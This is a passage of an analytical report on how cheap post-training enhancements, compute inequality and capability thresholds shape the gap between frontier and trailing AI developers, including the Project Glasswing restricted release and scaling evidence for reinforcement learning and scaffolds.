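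*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as focused on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning, which they no longer treat as a minor last step. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, warns that full post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for developers with fewer resources, much as pre-training did around the start of 2023. He considers this solvable, but only with a lot of funding.

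This seems to apply mainly to the frontier, judging by Xiaomi's figures. In October 2026, $2.6 million still paid for one reinforcement learning run that raised a strong model's score by 14 points. That excludes the cost of earlier experiments, and the run used thousands of chips, but many companies could afford it. Trailing developers can probably still buy a useful amount of reasoning training, but matching everything the leaders do with it has become much harder.

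### How unequal computing power is

The more compute these techniques need, the more it matters who has it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. The company used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, so these totals overstate what was available for building better models.

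Spending on research and development gives a more direct comparison with trailing developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock market filings from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column multiplies their figures together:

| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Implied spending on final runs |
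| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on all research and development compute but only about 15 times as much on final training runs, as one would expect if MiniMax saved on experiments by learning from the leaders. But the evidence is weak, and Denain and Wu consider the comparison inconclusive. Final runs made up a similar share of this spending at Z.ai and OpenAI, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one leaves out the training of its video models. It is clearer that most of the research and development compute spending at all three companies went to something other than the final runs. An enhancement that is cheap to use in a finished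 model can therefore have been expensive to discover, and a follower avoids that expense only if the method spreads.

The leaders' budgets have continued to grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure of almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the order among the leaders could change.

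Chinese developers will find it hard to match this with chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Huawei's chip production depends on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and is scarce. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers can partly make up for this shortfall by renting foreign compute or using smuggled Nvidia chips, so they are not limited to what Huawei can produce.

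### How large a lead?

How far ahead the leaders will stay is still uncertain. Ten times the compute gives a large advantage if the true performance curve is steep, but a very small one if it is nearly flat. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the model and make no claim about their slopes. The lead in time also depends on how fast efficiency improves. With constant budgets, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches each performance level about two years after the leader if efficiency triples every year, and one year after if it improves tenfold every year.

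Some evidence suggests that developers can differ greatly in compute but much less in performance. DW reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, despite American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to overall ability, but it would be surprising for Kimi K3 to come close on them if performance depended only on compute.

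The size of individual training runs may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ by 2023, so these runs grew less than tenfold in about three years, while Anthropic's total spending on compute grew far more. A follower may therefore afford a run of the same size long before it can match a leader's total budget. It would still need to know how to use the compute, so much of the leaders' advantage may lie in their experiments and unpublished methods. Such an advantage can last for years, but it can also disappear quickly when researchers change jobs or a rival works out the method.

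The leaders' compute can't outgrow everyone else's indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply. They would still have far more than anyone else, and smaller developers would have to compete for what was left.

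## The case that fixed capability thresholds matter more than the gap

Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a model good enough for the job. It may matter little to them that another developer has a better one. For harms like this, some researchers care less about who leads than about when a trailing developer's model passes a capability threshold. A cheap enhancement can bring that date forward whether the gap narrows, stays the same or widens.

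### A worked example

As in the earlier example, this illustration assumes that the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute and that both grow tenfold a year, so the follower is 12 months behind. Growing by a factor of x takes 12 × log₁₀(x) months, so a fivefold gain equals 8.4 months of growth.

| Gain from the enhancement | Ratio of effective compute | Long-run time lag | Leader passes a threshold sooner by | Follower passes it sooner by |
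| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 12 months | – | – |
| 5 for both | 10 | 12 months | 8.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 5 for the follower only | 2 | 3.6 months | 0 | 8.4 months |
| 10 for the leader, 5 for the follower | 20 | 15.6 months | 12 months | 8.4 months |

The last column is the same in every row because the date the follower passes a threshold depends only on its own gain. In the bottom row, the follower has fallen further behind the leader, yet its model becomes dangerous just as early as in the row where it has nearly caught up.

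The table assumes that the threshold was more than 8.4 months away. If it was closer, the follower passes it as soon as it adds the enhancement. The table also assumes that the enhancement helps with the harmful task as much as with everything else, which is often untrue.

### Two misleading measurements

The score gap can shrink or grow while the ratio stays the same. Suppose that a model with effective compute E, in arbitrary units, scores E/(E + 1) on a test. As E multiplies, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. Both developers adopt an enhancement with a gain of 5:

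| Effective compute before (leader, follower) | Scores before | Scores after | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 1 | 91% and 50% | 98% and 83% | falls from 41 points to 15 |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 9% and 1% | 33% and 5% | rises from 8 points to 29 |

When E is 10 for the leader and 1 for the follower, the leader is already near the top of the test and has little left to gain. When E is 0.1 for the leader and 0.01 for the follower, the enhancement lifts the leader onto the steep part of the curve while the follower is still on the flat part. Shared enhancements therefore seem to favor followers if we look only at easy tests, and leaders if we look only at hard ones.

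The time lag can also mislead, because it can change while the ratio stays the same. In the earlier example, a shared gain of 5 immediately cuts the measured lag from 12 months to 3.6, and a year later the lag is back at 12. The lag stays at 3.6 months until the follower overtakes the leader's best unenhanced model. After that, the follower is between that model and the leader's first enhanced one, so the lag is the time since the leader jumped from one to the other.

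The lag falls because the measurement compares the follower's enhanced model with the leader's older, unenhanced models. A single short lag measured soon after a new technique appears is therefore weak evidence that the follower is catching up. If such techniques kept arriving, everyone's capabilities would grow faster, and the lag would stay shorter for as long as that continued.

### Why a sufficient model may be enough

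Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A government that wants to know how fast the most advanced AI is progressing has a frontier target, and it can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A government that wants to stop a novice from engineering smallpox has a fixed-capability target. It has to keep a particular level of ability out of reach, and the access effect makes that level cheaper to reach every year. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

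Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Cheap enhancements add to the problem because people can apply them to models they already have. Davidson and colleagues point out that monitoring large training runs would not detect these enhancements.

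The frontier still matters in this argument because new dangers usually appear there first, as Capability X did in the example of the three actors. But a developer might pass some thresholds with a specialised model that is nowhere near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar models could help someone design a biological weapon.

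The capability threshold for a harm also depends on who is using the model. A state agency can make up for a weak model with its own experts, but an amateur needs a model that can do most of the task itself. For many harms the threshold is therefore more like a range, and each enhancement makes the harm feasible for somewhat less skilled people.

### Safety buffers

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but a model that seems safe today may prove dangerous once someone finds a better way to use it. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing each model with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on its abilities. They also propose a safety buffer, so that protective measures such as restricting access start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model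 succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a warning threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks.

The buffer has to be at least as large as the improvement enhancements could bring. To guard against a fivefold gain, a developer would have to start protecting models at a fifth of the effective compute at which they become dangerous. If another technique tripled that gain, protection would have to start at a fifteenth. Nobody knows how large the total gain could be. Davidson and colleagues suggest studying whether enhancements have a combined ceiling, which would show how large the buffer needs to be. Until then, a developer has to choose between a small buffer that may fail and a large one that restricts many harmless models.

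The developer of a closed model can use a smaller buffer because it can monitor use and block risky enhancements as they appear. An open-weight model needs a much larger buffer, which would have to cover every enhancement that anyone later invents for the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall released weights and that users can cheaply fine-tune away built-in safeguards. The buffer would also protect the public only if other developers used one too. The paper observes that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

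### Lead time as preparation time

If trailing developers will eventually pass a threshold, the time between the leader passing it and the others following is a chance to prepare. Pilz and colleagues call this the critical period, and Toner calls it an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can see from the leader's models what attackers will soon be able to do, and use the time to make attacks harder or less damaging. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as reducing the harm expected when a given capability has spread to a given extent.

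Many such preparations don't involve AI. Toner's examples include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, planning for recovery after large cyberattacks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner also supports delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities and trying to forecast them earlier, since both give people more time to prepare. But Toner opposes indefinite efforts to keep such capabilities from spreading, because the controls would become ever more invasive and less effective.

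The gap matters to this argument because it determines how long people have to prepare. In the worked example, a shared enhancement with a gain of 5 leaves the critical period for distant thresholds at 12 months, although that period starts 8.4 months sooner. But if the enhancement arrives the day after the leader passes a threshold, the follower reaches it in 3.6 months instead of 12. Although the temporary fall in the measured lag is a poor guide to who is winning, in this case it does reduce the time to prepare. Toner acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

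Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy of giving selected defenders a new model before everyone else. The head start is useful only if they put protections in place before attackers obtain a comparable model some other way, and before the public release. Commey assumes that both times are random, with a constant chance per year. If defenders deploy protections at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance that defenders finish first is:

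μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline has attackers taking about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95), a value chosen for the model and not a measurement. It gives these chances of success:

| Defenders' average time to deploy protections | Public release after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 32% | 44% | 50% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
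| 3 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |

With these values, halving the time defenders need helps more than doubling the head start. A cheap enhancement for open-weight models would hurt defenders by giving attackers a faster route to a substitute. If it halved the attackers' average time, the 64% in the middle of the table would fall to 50%.

Restricting a model also delays the defenders who don't get early access. Commey shows that a restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. Releasing the model to everyone would remove that advantage, but it would also help opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. None of the four release policies in Commey's analysis is best under all assumptions.

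### Defending with a stronger model

A capability threshold stays fixed only if defences stay the same. Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers may be able to use their better models to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Each fix raises the ability an attacker needs. Leaders can also run far more copies of their models, which could help even if the models were only slightly better.

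The relative gap then matters again, because a lead protects people only if it is longer than the time defenders take to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Suppose defenders get the leader's model immediately, use it to find every flaw it can, and take six months to fix them all. An attacker whose model is 12 months behind finds only flaws that were fixed six months ago, but one whose model is 3.6 months behind can exploit a newly found flaw for 2.4 months before the fix arrives.

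Toner accepts that this kind of defence can partly work in some cases, but treats it as one of several uses of the adaptation buffer. Pilz and colleagues point out that automated defences may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates new risks.

### Project Glasswing

The most important test so far began on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long. To give defenders a head start, it provided access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.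 Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms and organisations that had access with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

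The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by about two thirds because disclosures more than doubled while the number exploited stayed the same. Mosk's result is good evidence that disclosing many more flaws did not help attackers, and it fits Mosk's interpretation that the firms were finding flaws attackers had not yet discovered. But it doesn't show that attackers succeeded less often. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic chose the participants, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and the data don't cover whether users installed the fixes.

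Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos Preview gave defenders a special advantage. He denies that it finds flaws better than other models do and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The evidence for its lead is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks. On finding flaws, Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, but Mozilla may have searched harder with Mythos Preview.

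Repairs have been the main difficulty, at least for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and fixing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and maintainers had fixed 629 of those, or about 12%.

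Some of the unfixed reports were recent, and others were not worth fixing. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) describes the security company VulnCheck's analysis of 34 reports that Anthropic sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still under assessment. Even so, the queue is growing quickly. Between 8 September and 2 November, VulnCheck counted 11,813 new findings but only 15 more entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists fewer fixes than the dashboard total, so 15 is probably too low, but that discrepancy is far too small to explain the imbalance.

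Mosk's firms and the open-source projects had such different results partly because the firms were repairing their own code. Anthropic makes a similar comparison with business customers, who used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on access to frontier AI, warns that well-resourced defenders may gain from privileged access while other organisations and states fall further behind. In the other direction, Mosk found that independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, moved much of their effort to other vendors' code. A researcher who had previously worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

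Anthropic has gradually widened access, adding about 150 organisations in June and opening its most capable models to vetted security professionals in October. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is about the time between the launch and the November dashboard. A large software company can do a lot in that time, but it may not be enough for a volunteer project with dozens of unread reports.

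### Where defence may not scale

Software unusually favours defenders. They can find flaws with the same skills attackers would use, and can copy a fix to every machine at almost no cost. Biology has no equivalent of a software update. A vaccine or treatment must be tested, manufactured and distributed, and a better model speeds up only part of that work.

Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This evidence is limited and comes from fields where nobody has run anything like Project Glasswing. But if it is right, a leader's better model offers little protection once a weaker one is good enough to help make a weapon.

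Defenders would then have to make the other steps of an attack harder. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who has the knowledge but not the materials. These measures can work even if defenders don't have a better model than the attacker, but they take time to set up. If a capability still favours attackers too strongly, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of the models themselves. A cheap enhancement that brings an open-weight model past the threshold would be especially harmful, because it would leave less time to prepare and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

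## Whether enhancements add more to strong or to weak base models

Most of the calculations so far assume that both developers gain equally from a shared enhancement. But a shared technique increases the frontier developer's advantage in effective compute if it works better on stronger models, and reduces that advantage if it works better on weaker ones. Researchers disagree about which is more common, and the answer seems to depend on the technique.

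Suppose the compute-equivalent gain from an enhancement is proportional to C^γ, where C is training compute. Once both developers use the enhancement, a leader with R times the follower's training compute has R^(1+γ) times its effective compute. If γ is 0, both get the same gain and the ratio stays at R. For a tenfold advantage, γ = 0.3 raises the ratio to about 20 and γ = −0.3 lowers it to about 5.

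The effect on the time lag is milder. If the gain depends only on scale, the follower also gets the larger gain once its training runs are as big as the leader's today, so the lag need not lengthen much as long as the follower's training budget keeps growing. The lag lengthens more if the gain depends on something that doesn't come with scale, such as secret methods.

Most experiments report gains in percentage points, but the model that gains more points from an enhancement can have the smaller compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that on some test a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a weak model's score and 15 points to a stronger model's. If an enhancement adds 5 points to the weak model's score and 7.5 to the strong model's, the strong model gains more points, but its gain is equivalent to only about a threefold increase in compute, compared with tenfold for the weak model. Near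 the top of a test, the strong model can gain fewer points than the weak one but have the larger compute-equivalent gain.

### Early evidence favoured large models

In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, several techniques worked only once a model was big enough. Few-shot prompting, which means showing a model some solved examples, did little for small versions of GPT-3, while large versions could learn a task from the examples alone. Prompting a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more. Small versions of Toolformer, which Meta's researchers fine-tuned to call a calculator and a search engine, struggled to learn to use the tools.

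A plausible reason strong models gain more is that enhancements rely on the base model's abilities. Writing out its reasoning helps a model only if most of the steps are right, and a search engine is of little use to a model that can't write a sensible query.

The survey also gives results at two model sizes for adding text retrieval to existing models, which lets them look up similar passages while predicting text. On one dataset, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a plain model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a 425-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a plain one with 7.5 billion. Retrieval was therefore worth more than an 8-fold increase in parameters at the smaller size and more than a 17-fold increase at the larger. Both figures are lower bounds, so the true gains could be equal. On two other datasets, retrieval barely helped at any size.

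Davidson and colleagues therefore reported each gain only for the scale at which it was measured. But they expected new enhancements to become usable as models grew.

These thresholds probably no longer separate frontier developers from trailing ones. On the ECI, Epoch AI scores the original GPT-4 at 126 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 152. Any trailing developer with a model like Kimi K2.6 is far past the point where step-by-step reasoning or simple tool use starts to work. The early results are still relevant to someone running a very small model on a phone.

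### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

Reasoning training has a threshold of its own, which comes from the way it works. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm then scores it against the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

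Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same is true if every attempt succeeds. For groups of 16 independent attempts, the share of groups that can teach the model something is:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups with both successes and failures |
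| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99% |
| 99% | 15% |

A stronger base model can therefore learn much faster than a weak one on a fixed set of hard problems, but it may have nothing left to learn from an easy set. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in a controlled experiment. Reinforcement learning helped most when the base model had seen a limited number of moderately hard problems in pre-training. In that case, it raised the share of much harder problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by more than 22 points. It added only a little when pre-training had already covered much of the material.

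Developers can partly get around the threshold by choosing problems that suit their model. They can start a weak model on easier problems, but that training then covers things the stronger model can already do.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. It compares the base model to a Formula 1 team's chassis and engine, and post-training to the improvements the team makes during the season. On this view, a stronger base model gives post-training more to work with. The article argues from examples and doesn't compare gains across models. In one example, developers raised an open model's average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged, so a modest base model can also have a lot to draw out.

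### Reinforcement learning across model sizes

The most direct evidence comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied the same reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, tested on 500 others, and repeated each set-up three times. The failure rate L fell with reinforcement learning compute C according to:

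log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) measures how efficiently a model learns. For the base models, one of the fits gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The second column below follows from those values, and the third comes from a separate fit of how much each model could gain in total.

| Parameters | Cut in failure rate per tenfold increase in RL compute | Estimated total gain available | Score after training |
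| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 6% | 7 points | 18% |
| 7 billion | 10% | 19 points | 34% |
| 14 billion | 15% | 25 points | 45% |
| 32 billion | 20% | 33 points | 54% |
| 72 billion | 23% | 31 points | 61% |

Larger models gained more points and learned more from each unit of compute. The same seems to hold in compute-equivalent terms, at least for the smaller models. Subtracting the estimated gains from the final scores gives rough starting scores of 15% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 14-billion model and 30% for the 72-billion model. The trained 3-billion model scored between the untrained 7- and 14-billion models, as if it were three or four times larger. The trained 7-billion model scored close to the untrained 72-billion model, as if it were about ten times larger. The family has no untrained model strong enough to compare with the bigger trained models.

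However, the advantage of size levels off. Under the fitted formula, a tenfold increase in compute cuts failures by 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 23% for one with 72 billion, but would cut them by only 26% for one with 720 billion. Nobody has tested the formula at that size, and it covers only "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, while many of the largest models use only a fraction at a time. But if it is even roughly right, two developers with very large models would get similar returns from the same reinforcement learning.

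Xiaomi's results fit this, since its reinforcement learning cut the failure rates of both the smaller and the larger model by about a third. But Xiaomi spent nearly three times as much on the larger one, so the comparison wasn't controlled.

A base model's strength also depends on more than its size. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models, the results followed the same kind of curve, but the 70-billion-parameter version reached only about 50%, against 59% for the Qwen model of similar size. Training on mathematics barely helped with code or science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

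### How much the pre-training data matters

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, got a different result. They pre-trained one model with 1 billion parameters and another with 4 billion on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but it improved no more than the smaller one did.

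Another 1-billion-parameter model, pre-trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning, improved much more under reinforcement learning than either of the other two. Using about 20% more pre-training compute on relevant data therefore increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than using four times the compute to train a bigger model.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Tan and colleagues. The two models were both small and close in size. The 50 billion tokens were about 2.5 times what the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for the smaller model but only about 0.6 times what it recommends for the larger one, so too little data may have limited the larger model's performance. Still, the result is encouraging for trailing developers, because a developer that can't afford a larger model may be able to afford better data.

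Longer pre-training also makes reinforcement learning more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested 36 combinations of different amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning on chess models. A model's loss after pre-training predicted its score after reinforcement learning well. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and their rate of improvement rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

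The chess results look different if a model gets 16 attempts at each puzzle and needs only one success. By this measure, the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, improved sharply at the start of reinforcement learning, whereas the larger ones barely changed or got slightly worse. Apparently, the larger models could already often find the right move within 16 attempts, and training taught them to play it first. That helps someone who wants one good answer but adds little for someone who can easily generate many answers and check them.

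On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred, as expected under the elicitation view. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

Larger models seem to have a clearer advantage in tool use, at least among small models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under four reward schemes. The largest learned fastest, varied least during training and reached the highest success rates. When the only reward was for finishing the whole task, the smallest model struggled to make clear progress early on. This may be because it rarely finished a task and so had little to learn from, a problem that rewarding partial progress could reduce.

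### Extra attempts and thinking time

A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it use more compute when it answers. The gain depends on the method for picking the final answer.

Majority voting helps when a model's most common answer is the right one. Suppose one model gets a problem right 40% of the time, with its mistakes scattered among many different answers, while a weaker model gets it right 20% of the time but makes one particular mistake 30% of the time. With enough votes, the stronger model's success rate rises to almost 100% and the weaker model's falls to almost zero, so voting widens the gap between them.

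With an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, a model needs only one correct attempt to solve a problem. If attempts are independent, 16 of them raise a 10% success rate to 81% but a 1% success rate only to 15%, so the stronger model gains far more percentage points. On easier problems the weaker model gains more, because models that succeed 50% and 90% of the time both reach nearly 100%.

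The weaker model can also make up for its lower success rate by making more attempts. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it needs about ten attempts to match one attempt by a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Davidson and colleagues give an extreme example from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. A 300-million-parameter model that generated a million candidate solutions per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model that generated a thousand. Training the larger model took about 100 times as much compute. But a developer with the larger model and enough chips could also generate a million candidates.

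Longer reasoning is harder to analyse than repeated attempts, because each step depends on the ones before. With more time, a weak model may catch its earlier mistakes, or it may base further steps on them. Extra time is useful partly because of reasoning training, so the gain from longer reasoning probably depends on how well the developer has done that training as well as on the base model.

### Scaffolds

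A scaffold can add more to either the stronger or the weaker model, depending on what it does. If a task has 20 steps and any error ruins the result, a scaffold that gives models the tools and memory to attempt it helps the more reliable model much more. A model that is 99% reliable per step succeeds 82% of the time, while one that is 90% reliable succeeds only 12% of the time. If the scaffold also detects every error and allows one retry per step, the weaker model gains more, rising from 12% to 82% while the stronger one rises from 82% to nearly 100%.

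Real scaffolds do some of both, and they rarely detect every error. A weak model may miss its mistakes if it has to check its own work, but it gets the full benefit if an outside program does the checking.

This makes the published comparisons hard to interpret. For example, Davidson and colleagues based their estimate for an agent scaffold on a comparison in which GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. The comparison doesn't show how much GPT-4 would have gained from the scaffold. The leaderboard that Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed is better suited to the question because it runs each model under several scaffolds. Some models did worse with a specialised scaffold, so how well a scaffold suits a particular model may matter as much as the model's general strength.

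### Does the same hold for pre-training methods?

Researchers have studied dependence on scale more carefully for changes to pre-training, though these are not cheap enhancements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which mainly benefit large models and do little for small ones or even harm them.

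Several changes were tested on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, and the gain was calculated from how many steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified one.

| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation (steadies the signals inside the network) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
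| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to run the attention mechanism | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (links each word to fewer earlier words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent changes harmed the small model and barely harmed the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But these figures are questionable, because both changes gave the larger model a lower loss than the unmodified version had. Under the paper's definition, that should produce a gain of at least 1.

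The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by almost half as the model roughly doubled in size. A trend like that would favour small developers, but two model sizes and a short training run are too little to establish one. If the gain kept falling at that rate, it would disappear at around 220 million parameters, yet developers use layer normalisation or close relatives of it in models thousands of times larger.

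In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested even smaller models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, but at more sizes. They compared a modern transformer with a version without four later improvements, including rotary embeddings and a newer form of normalisation. The modern version's advantage hardly changed with scale. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design, however, clearly grew as compute increased.

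They then extrapolated to the scale of 2023. Of an estimated 3,360-fold improvement since 2012, the switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data (the Chinchilla law) accounted for a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress. Because the extrapolation covers about a millionfold increase in compute, a small error in the measured slope would change the total a lot, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

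Their results also show that measured progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one further improvement appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so it makes no progress over time. Once everyone uses transformers, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still needs ten times as much to match it, but that tenfold difference now produces a larger gap in performance than it did with LSTMs.

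Scale may matter more for discovering methods than for using them. Josephson, a co-author of the Sanderson paper, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that large laboratories have an edge because the most valuable ideas can look useless in small tests. Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, lead author of the 2023 survey, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can run full-scale tests. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips, more than most independent researchers can get.

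None of these experiments tested reinforcement learning, longer thinking or scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues say that such methods may also depend on scale, but they offer no evidence for or against this. A trailing developer that starts from someone else's open-weight model benefits from the methods used to pre-train it without having to run them at scale.

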